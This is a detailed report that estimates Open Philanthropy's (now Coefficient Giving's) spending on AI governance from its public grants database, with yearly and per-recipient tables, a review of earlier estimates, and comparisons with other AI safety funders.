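# How much Open Philanthropy has spent on AI governance, according to its public grants database

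## What the grants database records and which grants count as AI governance

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco, and the largest philanthropic funder of work on the risks of advanced AI. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history, its staff worked mainly on giving away Good Ventures' money. It changed its name partly because outsiders confused it with Good Ventures while it was doing more and more work for other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It reports a total of over $8 billion in more than 6,000 grants since 2014.

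One of its 14 funds deals with AI. The fund was called Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence until October 2025, when it became Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced the change. In this report, "the AI fund" refers to the fund under either name. It supports technical research as well as work on AI governance, which concerns the laws, policies and institutions around AI. The public records list grants but give no total for governance, so anyone who wants that total has to pick out the governance grants and add them up.

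Until Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, all its grants were in one central database. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund now has its own database, which includes "the vast majority" of its grants; a few stay private, and others appear some months late.

### One entry, field by field

SeedAI is an American group that works on AI policy. Its entry on the old site, Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support*, has the same parts as the others there:

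- Title: SeedAI — General Support
- Recipient: SeedAI
- Amount: $1,610,178
- Date of the award: March 2025
- Focus area: Potential Risks from Advanced AI, a short form of the AI fund's old name
- Description: two sentences, which mention policy approaches to AI testing and evaluation, and the development of technologies that reduce risks

The amount is the full sum committed, even if it is paid over several years. For example, a University of Texas grant for research on AI safety and complexity theory is $1,650,000 over three years. A grant's length appears only in its description, if at all, so the amount and date fields alone are not enough to divide the money among the years it covers.

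An entry can also cover more than one grant. Good Ventures describes a February 2025 award to GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute) as two grants totalling $2,995,207, but they share a single entry. For November 2024, Open Philanthropy listed two GovAI entries with the same title, one for $400,000 and one for $600,000. Removing duplicates by title would wrongly leave one of these out of the total.

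The descriptions say Open Philanthropy "recommended" a grant because the organisation generally does not pay grants itself. It passes recommendations to a sister entity or to partners such as Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*.

None of these fields marks a grant as governance. The only evidence for SeedAI is the word "policy" in the description, which is the field researchers are most likely to lack. The spreadsheet version of the old database, preserved in DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, has five columns: grant, organization name, focus area, amount and date. It describes the SeedAI grant only as "General Support". Recent grants are even harder to classify, because Coefficient Giving wrote summaries for most grants only from 2012 to the middle of 2025.

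### Why the AI fund is the wrong filter

The focus area is the closest thing in the database to a subject label, but adding up every grant in the AI fund would include far too much work outside governance. The fund's current page, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists a total of more than 570 grants across four kinds of work: technical safety research, governance and policy, capacity building (training and recruiting people for the field), and projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon.

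How much too much depends on where one draws the line. A run of 25 entries that Open Philanthropy listed under the AI fund, with awards from around the start of 2025, gives some idea. Together they come to about $29.6 million, if one fills in the Texas complexity-theory grant, whose amount is blank in the list. Some are plainly technical, such as $1,557,000 for Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, or $775,000 for the InterACT Lab at Berkeley. Six are fairly plainly governance:

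- Oxford AI Governance Initiative, $5,423,018
- GovAI, general support, $2,995,207
- SeedAI, $1,610,178
- Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in EU tech policy, $461,069
- GovAI, field-building, $441,613
- Institute for Security and Technology, on export controls for AI chips, $240,597

These six total $11.2 million, or 38% of the money. Adding two grants on the same list for policy advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general, to Global Shield and Good Ancestors Policy, raises the share to 48%. The list also includes $3.6 million for research at MIT on AI trends and impacts and $4.1 million for Epoch AI, which studies the pace of progress in machine learning. Governments use this sort of research, though it is not about governments. Including it as well brings the share to 74%. That still leaves out a $615,000 grant for technical work whose purpose is oversight. It funds work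 on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let an auditor check a claim about an AI system without seeing its secrets.

In this sample, counting the whole AI fund as governance money would overstate governance spending by more than a third under a very generous definition of governance, and would give more than two and a half times the actual amount under a strict one. The sample is too small for its percentages to be applied to other years.

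The filter also misses grants that partly fund AI governance. ERA, which runs research fellowships, received £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) for two fellowship programmes on AI risk and a conference on technical AI governance. Only the conference is expressly about governance, and there is no public breakdown of the money. Open Philanthropy put the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, outside the AI fund. It did the same with a grant of $6.65 million over two years to FAR.AI, whose events and outreach were meant to build the fields of safety research and governance together, according to the text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. Open Philanthropy combines these fields deliberately. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited applications, in a single call, for work that builds capacity in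 technical alignment research, AI governance and policy, and several other fields.

The boundary has not become clearer since the renaming. Capacity building is one of the AI fund's stated purposes, but a separate fund, described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, also pays for fellowships and field-building and has given more than $400 million in total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside overview of AI safety funders, draws on the public grants of both funds for this or a similar reason.

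GovAI's February 2025 grant is labeled differently in different copies of the database. Open Philanthropy's own list had it under Potential Risks from Advanced AI, while Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* has it under Global Catastrophic Risks, even though the grant description reproduced there also places it under Potential Risks from Advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* shows the same discrepancy for a $4.1 million grant. Open Philanthropy's old site probably grouped its AI work under a wider heading called Global Catastrophic Risks, and Longterm Wiki's data probably carries that heading instead of the focus area. A filter on the AI label therefore finds both grants in Open Philanthropy's list but misses them, a total of $7.1 million, in Longterm Wiki's copy.

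Some grants belong to two areas. Open Philanthropy assigned the $2,320,000 grant for Global Shield to both AI and biosecurity, though its list displayed only AI. Good Ventures' parallel database has a column for all of a grant's topics, but adding up each topic separately counts some grants twice. Amounts can also differ between the two databases. The Good Ancestors Policy grant is $523,800 in Good Ventures' database and $580,236 in Open Philanthropy's list, under the same title. A later top-up or a currency conversion could account for the difference. A total therefore needs the name and date of the database copy it came from.

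### Muehlhauser's list of 37 grants

Open Philanthropy once sorted its own grants by how much they served AI governance, in Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* at the end of 2020. Muehlhauser defined AI governance as the local or global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. Institutions include governments, companies and other bodies. He counted both research on what good governance would be and attempts to get it adopted.

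Within that field, Open Philanthropy looked for work that might improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Recipients did not have to share this concern. Much of the work was on nearer-term, more ordinary policy questions, and Muehlhauser was willing to fund it if it had a decent chance of helping in the long run.

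In a footnote he listed every grant that Open Philanthropy had made so far at least partly for its hoped-for effect on AI governance. The list is based on the funder's motive, whereas the definition concerns the subject of the work, so it includes some grants that an outsider would be unlikely to pick. For example, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, appears three times, partly because Open Philanthropy wanted such groups to give advice on careers in AI policy. The database does not record motive, so nobody outside the organisation could have rebuilt the list from the entries alone.

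The list has 37 grants from 2015 to 2020, each with a rough estimate of how much of it went to governance. The estimate is over 90% for 22 grants, between 35% and 90% for 4, and under 35% for 11. The grants over 90% went to think tanks and university projects with a definite policy subject, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center. Those under 35% went mostly to general-purpose organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which worked on many kinds of catastrophic risk.

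Muehlhauser called the shares "just guesses" and wrote that they had no official role in budgeting. He chose the cutoffs of 35% and 90% for convenience. Still, his guesses drew on inside knowledge of the grants, which later outside estimates lack.

The bands matter most for large grants, and the best example is the one to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years, and Good Ventures gives the same figures. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and most of its work was technical AI research. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. But Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership that accompanied the grant. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to press for alignment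 research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

Perhaps very little of the $30 million grant was spent on governance, but quite a lot of it counts as governance if judged by the purpose of the board seat. Muehlhauser put the grant in the middle band, 35% to 90%, so between $10.5 million and $27 million of it would count. That $16.5 million range comes from a single grant on the list and is about ten times the size of the SeedAI grant.

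### A narrow and a broad count

A single total would have to hide that gap, so it makes more sense to keep two. The narrow count is the full amount committed in grants that are almost wholly for governance. The broad count adds a share of each mixed grant. Both ignore the fund label and take a grant from wherever it sits in the records. For the 37 grants on Muehlhauser's list the bands supply the shares:

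| Muehlhauser's estimate | Grants | Narrow count | Broad count, low end | Broad count, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% governance | 22 | Full amount | Full amount | Full amount |
| 35% to 90% | 4 | Nothing | 35% | 90% |
| Under 35% | 11 | Nothing | Nothing | 35% |

OpenAI therefore adds nothing to the narrow count and between $10.5 million and $27 million to the broad one. Counting grants in the top band at full value overstates the narrow count slightly, by at most a tenth of each grant. Leaving out all governance work inside general-purpose organisations understates it by more, since a funder that prefers to give general support will fund a good deal of such work.

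Grants after 2020 have no bands, so they have to be sorted by title and description. GovAI and the Oxford initiative fairly clearly belong in the narrow count. ERA and FAR.AI are mixed, and so is Global Shield, because its advocacy covers more than AI. Any share of their grants counted as AI governance is an outsider's assumption, and a broad figure for these years means little unless that assumption is stated with it.

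Research on AI trends is hard to classify. Muehlhauser put a 2020 grant to MIT for work by a researcher named Thompson at over 90%, but he put AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, in the middle band. The 2025 MIT grant on trends and impacts could follow either precedent. Counting this $3.6 million grant would raise the strict governance total for the 25 entries above from $11.2 million to $14.8 million.

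## AI governance grants by year and by recipient

Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020 that its spending on AI governance "fluctuates greatly from year to year", depending on how much time staff had for the area and especially on which opportunities they happened to find. The number of grants on his list rose from two in 2019 (to CSET and 80,000 Hours) to seventeen in 2020. But Open Philanthropy probably spent more in 2019, because the CSET grant alone was $55 million.

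The yearly totals below are this reference's own sums and are minimums. The narrow count covers 21 grants worth $149.9 million. Most of the amounts come from Open Philanthropy's site in 2025, before the renaming. For 2015 to 2020, the table also gives the number of grants on Muehlhauser's list, with grants that were over 90% governance before the slash and mixed grants after it. A dash means the total includes no grants for that year, though the funder may have made several.

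| Year | Muehlhauser's list (over 90% / mixed) | Narrow count, at least | Broad count, at least | Grants in the sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 / 1 | $0 | — | |
| 2016 | 1 / 3 | — | — | |
| 2017 | 3 / 3 | — | $10.5M to $27.0M | OpenAI (broad only) |
| 2018 | 3 / 4 | — | — | |
| 2019 | 1 / 1 | $55.0M | $55.0M | CSET |
| 2020 | 14 / 3 | — | — | |
| 2021 | | $46.9M | $46.9M | CSET (two) |
| 2022 | | $0.1M | $0.1M | Horizon Institute |
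| 2023 | | $11.8M | $11.8M | Horizon Institute |
| 2024 | | $1.0M | $1.0M | GovAI (two) |
| 2025 | | $16.1M | $18.4M to $22.1M | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, GovAI (two), SeedAI; FAR.AI (broad only) |
| 2024 or 2025 | | $16.1M | $17.7M to $20.4M | RAND, Oxford (two), five smaller grants; three mixed grants (broad only) |
| Year uncertain | | $2.9M | $2.9M | RAND, GovAI |
| 2026 | | — | — | |
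| Total | 22 / 15 | $149.9M | $164.4M to $187.2M | |

The largest gap is in 2020. The sum includes none of the fourteen grants Open Philanthropy made that year almost entirely for governance, to recipients such as the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm WestExec. The figures for 2022 to 2024 are also far too low. The table omits support that RAND, a large American policy research institute, received in July 2024. It also omits support that GovAI received in October 2024, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*. The drop after 2021 is therefore not evidence that Open Philanthropy cut back.

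Eight grants are in a separate row because their exact year is unclear. The largest is a $6 million gift to RAND. Open Philanthropy described it as following the July 2024 support and stopped writing most of its grant summaries in mid-2025, so the gift must fall between those dates. If all eight grants belong to 2025, the narrow count for that year is at least $32.2 million.

The date of one GovAI grant, $441,613 for field-building, is doubtful. Longterm Wiki dates it to February 2025, but the text it reproduces describes the grant as following support from December 2021, and GovAI had received several grants in between. The grant may date from around 2022 and someone may have entered the wrong date, or Open Philanthropy may have meant its last grant for field-building in particular. Open Philanthropy's own list places the grant among awards from around the start of 2025, which somewhat favours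 the later date. The table leaves the year open, and the sum is too small to matter much either way.

For the years after 2020, the broad count is based on the assumption that four mixed grants fall in Muehlhauser's middle band, 35% to 90%. These are the grants to FAR.AI, Global Shield and Good Ancestors, and a $1,866,559 grant to the Center for AI Safety, which does research, field-building and advocacy. According to Open Philanthropy, the $580,236 for Good Ancestors is the total of two grants, which probably explains why Good Ventures' database has a lower figure under the same title.

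### The largest recipients

The same 21 grants give the following ranking.

| Recipient | Total, at least | Grants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | $101.9M | 3 | Launch and general support of a think tank on security and emerging technology |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.9M | 2 | General support; it places technology experts in government |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5M | 1 | AI policy research |
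| RAND | $8.5M | 2 | Technology and Security Policy Center; policy training and research |
| University of Oxford | $5.7M | 2 | AI Governance Initiative; a project on protecting AI systems from cyber theft |
| GovAI | $4.4M | 5 | General support and field-building |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3.0M | 1 | Issue promotion, policy research and education |
| SeedAI | $1.6M | 1 | General support |
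| Tony Blair Institute | $0.6M | 1 | Papers, roundtables and policy briefings |
| Training for Good | $0.5M | 1 | EU tech policy fellowship |

CSET received 68% of the total, and the top five recipients received 93%. Both shares are surely too high, since small grants are the most likely to be missing. CSET's share would fall below half if the total is missing more than $54 million in grants to other recipients, which is easily possible because it includes almost nothing for 2020, 2022 and 2024.

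Still, some concentration is to be expected given how Open Philanthropy's grants vary in size. Vasco Grilo analysed 107 of its AI grants, including technical ones, in *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* (2022). He could firmly reject a normal distribution of grant sizes (p = 3 × 10⁻²⁰), but not a lognormal one (p = 0.3), in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve. Under a lognormal distribution, most grants would be fairly small and a few would be enormous, so one grant could make up most of a year's total.

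CSET's first grant was for $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, and Good Ventures reports the same amount and length. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It wanted policymakers to have good advice before the demand for government action on AI grew, and thought this was the best chance it would see for some time. It also worried that CSET could draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation.

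Open Philanthropy gave CSET two more grants in 2021: $8 million in January and $38,920,000 over three years in August. A news item on CSET's website puts the latest of its three rounds of funding at $42 million, about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy's figure for August. It is unclear why the figures differ. With either figure, the three grants total a little over $100 million, which matches the news item.

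CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was much of the case for the first grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny later became president of RAND, and both RAND gifts in the table were for him to spend at his discretion. He gave the $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Trevor Levin of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team recommended that gift, which is good evidence that it belongs in the narrow count. The other gift, of $2.5 million, went partly to technology policy training, according to Open Philanthropy. It has no clear date, but Matheny became RAND's president only in 2022.

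The Horizon figure comes from tax filings, which record payments, whereas the other figures come from the database, which records commitments. Granted AI, a website that compiles such filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists another $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2022. It also lists $7,527,232 from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024, oddly labelled "health". That trust manages donor-advised funds, accounts through which donors can give without being named in the filing. Some or all of this money could have come from Good Ventures, or it could have come from someone else, so the table leaves it out. If it all came from Good Ventures, Horizon's total would rise to $19.4 million.

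Horizon's fellows also work on subjects other than AI, such as biotechnology. CSET also covers emerging technology in general, but Muehlhauser estimated that over 90% of its 2019 grant was for governance. The table treats Horizon the same way.

GovAI's place in the ranking is misleadingly low. Its total includes two grants for which Good Ventures gives a combined figure of $2,995,207, two smaller ones from November 2024, and the field-building grant with the doubtful date. It omits three earlier grants on Muehlhauser's list: a 2017 grant to Yale and a 2018 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, both for the work of GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, and a 2020 grant to the institute for GovAI itself. It also omits the support from December 2021 and October 2024. GovAI seems to have received money more often than any other organisation in the table, mostly in modest amounts.

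The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, received the most grants up to 2020, with four that were over 90% governance. The Wilson Center received three, and CSET only one.

Many of the newer recipients work closer to practical politics. The Center for Responsible Innovation received $3 million over two years for promoting AI issues, policy work and education, according to Open Philanthropy. The Tony Blair Institute received $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and briefings. Muehlhauser's priorities in 2020 already included advocacy, but only for goals that Open Philanthropy had come to think would help. He warned that for many policy goals, including tighter regulation, his team did not know whether success would be good or bad. In his worked example, a one-in-five chance of doing harm halves the expected value of a $1 million grant, even if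 its chance of doing good stays the same.

Two judgements about what counts as governance could change the ranking considerably. On the broad count, OpenAI would rank second at the high end of its range ($27 million) but fourth at the low end ($10.5 million). The tables also do not count Epoch AI's research as governance. In 2026 Epoch AI received a renewal of $68 million over three years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Muehlhauser was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the renewal. Counting it and the $4.1 million grant from 2025 would put Epoch AI second, with at least $72.1 million, and cut CSET's share from 68% to 46%.

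### Committed and annualised amounts

The yearly table, like the database, uses amounts committed, which are the right measure of what the funder decided in a given year but a poor measure of how much recipients had to spend. Dividing each grant evenly over the years it covers gives very different yearly figures, for example for the CSET grants and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy grant.

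In April 2025, Open Philanthropy committed $11.5 million to the institute over two years. CSET's first grant was 4.8 times as large but covered five years, so it averaged $11 million a year, 1.9 times the institute's $5.75 million. The table below spreads all four grants over calendar years, starting from the month of the award. CSET's $8 million grant has no stated length, so it appears entirely under 2021.

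| Year | CSET, committed | CSET, annualised | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, committed | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $55.0M | $11.0M | | |
| 2020 | $0 | $11.0M | | |
| 2021 | $46.9M | $24.4M | | |
| 2022 | $0 | $24.0M | | |
| 2023 | $0 | $24.0M | | |
| 2024 | $0 | $7.6M | | |
| 2025 | | | $11.5M | $4.3M |
| 2026 | | | $0 | $5.8M |
| 2027 | | | $0 | $1.4M |

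CSET, Open Philanthropy's largest governance project, had about $24 million a year from these grants in 2022 and 2023, when two of them overlapped. The committed totals for those years don't include this money because they count grants by award date. For comparison, Epoch AI's renewal comes to $22.7 million a year.

Annualised amounts can also be inaccurate, because recipients need not spend a grant evenly or on schedule. Under Open Philanthropy's terms, CSET's $38.9 million grant from August 2021 would run out in the summer of 2024, but CSET expected the money to last through 2025. Spreading the grant over that longer period lowers the annual amount from $13 million to about $8.8 million.

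Most of the other grants are small or short, so annualising them changes little. GovAI's $600,000 grant from November 2024 covers three years, or $200,000 a year.

### Grilo's forecast for 2025

Lumpy grants also make trends hard to see, as Grilo's forecast shows. He fitted a straight line to the yearly totals of all AI grants from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. He identified the grants by their labels on Open Philanthropy's website, because the downloadable spreadsheet had only three under the AI label. The line rose by $9.3 million a year. Grilo extended it, assumed inflation of 1.75% a year, and predicted $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus predicted $70.4 million and $125 million for those years.

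The line had an R² of about 40%, so it accounted for only 40% of the variation between years. It was fitted to just seven data points, two of which include grants to CSET. The line implies that all AI grants in those seven years came to about $216 million in 2020 dollars, and CSET's three grants make up nearly half of that. The fit therefore depended heavily on when one think tank got its money. Grilo was 90% confident that the yearly amount had grown, but he got this figure by subtracting the p-value (0.114) from one, which is not what a p-value means. The trend was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

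The actual amount in 2025 was more than three times his forecast. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its 2024 total nearly matched Grilo's forecast for 2030. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a higher figure for 2025, about $400 million in 226 grants, based on the public lists of two funds.

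These totals do not cover quite the same grants as Grilo's. He counted only the AI focus area, while Coefficient Giving says its figures cover technical safety, security and field-building. Some of that field-building would have been outside the old focus area, but 70% of the 2025 total would have to be outside it to bring the figure down to $105 million, which seems unlikely. Coefficient Giving's description also does not mention governance and policy. If its figures exclude that work, the forecast was even further off.

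The forecast was too low mainly because it assumed the same increase every year, whereas actual commitments doubled from 2024 to 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026. Statistical uncertainty in the slope explains only part of the miss, since the steepest slope within a 90% confidence interval would have given about $180 million for 2025, roughly half of what Coefficient Giving committed. Coefficient Giving attributes the growth to a belief that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and to a decision to make larger grants faster, neither of which could have been inferred from the grants up to 2021.

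## Comparison with technical safety funding and with other funders

Coefficient Giving publishes yearly totals for technical AI safety but not for governance. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, lists technical giving of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, the latter across more than 200 grants. The governance grants identified for those two years total at least $33.2 million on the narrow count, or 16% of the $203 million for technical work. That percentage is certainly too low, because Berger's figures cover everything the technical programme gave, while the governance sum has known gaps.

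Open Philanthropy has no published total for governance spending, but it wrote in a late 2023 hiring notice that its AI governance and policy team aimed to give away more than $100 million a year. It added that a new hire for US policy advocacy would probably direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. If the team met its target in 2024, it gave more than twice as much as the technical team. In 2025, $100 million would have been less than two thirds of the technical total, so technical funding may well have exceeded governance funding that year.

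Even the governance team's total would not match total spending on governance, because governance and technical work overlap. Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*, a job notice from late 2025, describes part of that team's work as supporting groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI systems. Much of what those groups do is technical. Some technical grants also support governance. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that about $25 million of the technical grants in 2024, roughly half the total, went to benchmarks for AI agents. The US and UK governments already used some of these benchmarks to help judge whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

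### Why technical giving more than tripled

For years the technical programme was short of staff. All three people running it left for other roles in 2021. Its next head, Ajeya Cotra, estimated that it had recommended about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra (2023) thought more staff could fairly easily at least double that amount.

The total nearly doubled in 2024, but Berger still thought it was too low. He blamed difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier technical grants. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more useful, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

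In early 2025 the technical team, under a new head, Peter Favaloro, published a request for proposals. The team listed the research directions it wanted to fund and offered at least $40 million. Open Philanthropy also changed its approval process for these grants so that the team could move faster. Berger says the request contributed to the rise. Grants totaling the $40 million minimum would account for only a little over a third of the $111 million increase, so either the team awarded much more than that under the request or it also expanded its other grants.

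Technical work also grew faster than the rest of the portfolio. Coefficient Giving reports totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 across technical safety, security and field-building. If those totals include Berger's figures, the technical share rose from 27% to 45%, and the other two areas together grew by 59%, from $122 million to $194 million.

The governance team also launched its first request for proposals in 2024, on six subjects, but Berger gave no amount for it. Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the AI teams have since put more effort into creating new organisations. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Berger warned in March 2026 that, partly for this reason, AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to nearly triple.

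Governance should account for a good part of that growth. A new US AI policy team was hiring in the summer of 2026, and Coefficient Giving expects each new grantmaker to handle tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. Five grantmakers at $20 million each would match the whole governance team's minimum target from 2023.

### Why subtraction does not give governance spending

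The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 at about $400 million in the summer of 2026 and at $409 million in its 1 November version. Subtracting the $157 million for technical work leaves about $250 million, but most of that could be for something other than governance.

The Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund accounts for $85 million of the $409 million. Without it, the $250 million remainder falls to $167 million, all from the AI fund, and that still includes capacity building and other work outside governance. A single grant can also make a large difference. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, about a tenth of the $250 million.

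Subtracting Coefficient Giving's wider figure of $351 million instead leaves only $58 million for governance and everything else. The two remainders differ by a factor of more than four. Neither is a reliable upper or lower limit, because the $409 million is a sum of published grants, while the $157 million and $351 million are internal totals that may include unpublished ones.

### McAleese's totals up to 2024

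Outside estimates for earlier years also combine governance and technical safety work. Stephen McAleese used the grants database to estimate that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by the end of 2024, or 12% of all its giving. The median grant was $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million. His *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2025) gives $46 million for 2023 alone.

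McAleese's $46 million happens to equal Berger's figure for technical work in 2024, but it covers a different year and a wider subject. For example, it includes $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which Berger lists among the governance team's grantees. Cotra estimated that technical grants in 2023 had reached only about $25 million by October, so a good part of the $46 million was probably not technical.

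It is less clear how much of the $336 million went to governance. McAleese limits AI safety to research on risks from advanced AI, but he also describes CSET and GovAI as doing non-technical AI safety work. CSET's three grants would make up 30% of his total if he counted them. There is weak evidence that he didn't. To explain why the yearly totals vary so much, he cites an $11 million grant to a technical research centre at Berkeley, when CSET's $55 million grant would have been a far better example.

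He also quotes an older estimate that has the same problem. The careers group 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Open Philanthropy committed more than that to CSET alone that year, so the estimate must either exclude the CSET grant or spread it over several years.

Open Philanthropy's lead over the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has grown since 2023. By McAleese's count, SFF spent about $30 million on AI safety that year, and Open Philanthropy spent about one and a half times as much. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's technical grants alone were 4.5 times SFF's entire $35 million.

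### Other funders in 2025 and 2026

The table below uses the November version of the bulletin. All the amounts are for AI safety in general, including technical research and field-building.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Muehlhauser's forecast for Good Ventures' money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page since removed |
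| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Results of its main grant round |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its upper limit for all its causes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate, based partly on grants it was finalising in June |
| Astralis Foundation | — | $100M | Its target in a job notice |
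| Five smaller funders | $7M | $78M | Mixed |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the amount expected in 2026, although its own giving would more than double. Its share may fall by less than this, because many of the other funders' figures are targets. Estimates for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, show how uncertain these figures are. In the summer, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling six months of growth in Longview's published running total. The November figure is $150 million lower. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also funds animal welfare, so not all of its $100 million will go to AI.

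The totals also count some money twice, because several of these funders give to one another. The other funders are less independent of Coefficient Giving than they appear in the table. SFF recommended $63.1 million in its main round in 2026. Tallinn is providing $34.1 million of this, almost exactly what SFF recommended in all of 2025. The other $29.0 million is from Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures and accounts for nearly all of SFF's growth.

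### How much of the other funders' money goes to governance

Few of these funders publish enough detail to work out what share of their spending goes to governance. The share is easiest to estimate for Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Its $10 million in 2025 went to 27 projects under a programme for foundational research on AI safety science, so its governance share was probably close to zero.

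The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, is outside the table but has published its grants for 2025. There were eight, worth $7.08 million in total. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the three largest were:

- Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, $2.3 million
- IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, $1.95 million
- HITRECORD, a media company, $1 million

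The first two could plausibly count as governance grants, but both organisations also deal with technical questions. Counting half of each gives a governance share of 30% ($2.1 million), and counting them in full gives 60% ($4.3 million). The five smaller grants total about $1.8 million, and counting all of them as well would raise the share to 86%. On any of these assumptions, the institute gave less to governance than Open Philanthropy, whose identified governance grants for 2025 total at least $16.1 million.

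There is only indirect evidence about larger funders. Longview Philanthropy's job notice *US AI Policy Grantmaker* shows that Longview has a team for US AI policy, but not how much the team gives. AI governance is Macroscopic's only named AI programme. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, and its named grantees include the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. Macroscopic and Astralis may both give a larger share to governance than Coefficient Giving does.

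But they are unlikely to have given more in dollars in 2025. Even if only a tenth of Coefficient Giving's $409 million went to governance, or about $41 million, Longview would have had to spend two thirds of its AI money on governance to match it, and Macroscopic's entire $30 million would not have been enough.

Trace, a funding database run by the online funding platform Manifund, could in principle settle the question. As of November 2026, it covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject tags and may have got some wrong. It also warns that Trace's totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses. Anyone using Trace to calculate a governance total would need to check at least the largest grants by hand.

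### Foundations with other reasons to fund AI policy

Some foundations fund AI policy as part of their work on democracy, rights or employment, and lists of AI safety funders mostly leave them out. The largest such effort is probably Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations that includes MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Packard. In October 2025 it announced $500 million over five years. This averages $100 million a year, as much as Open Philanthropy's governance target in 2023, but it also covers subjects such as education and culture. The $500 million is a pledge, and adding it to the grants its members report would count the same money twice.

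Pledges can be a poor guide to grants. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety but seems never to have paid it out. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million. By November, it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

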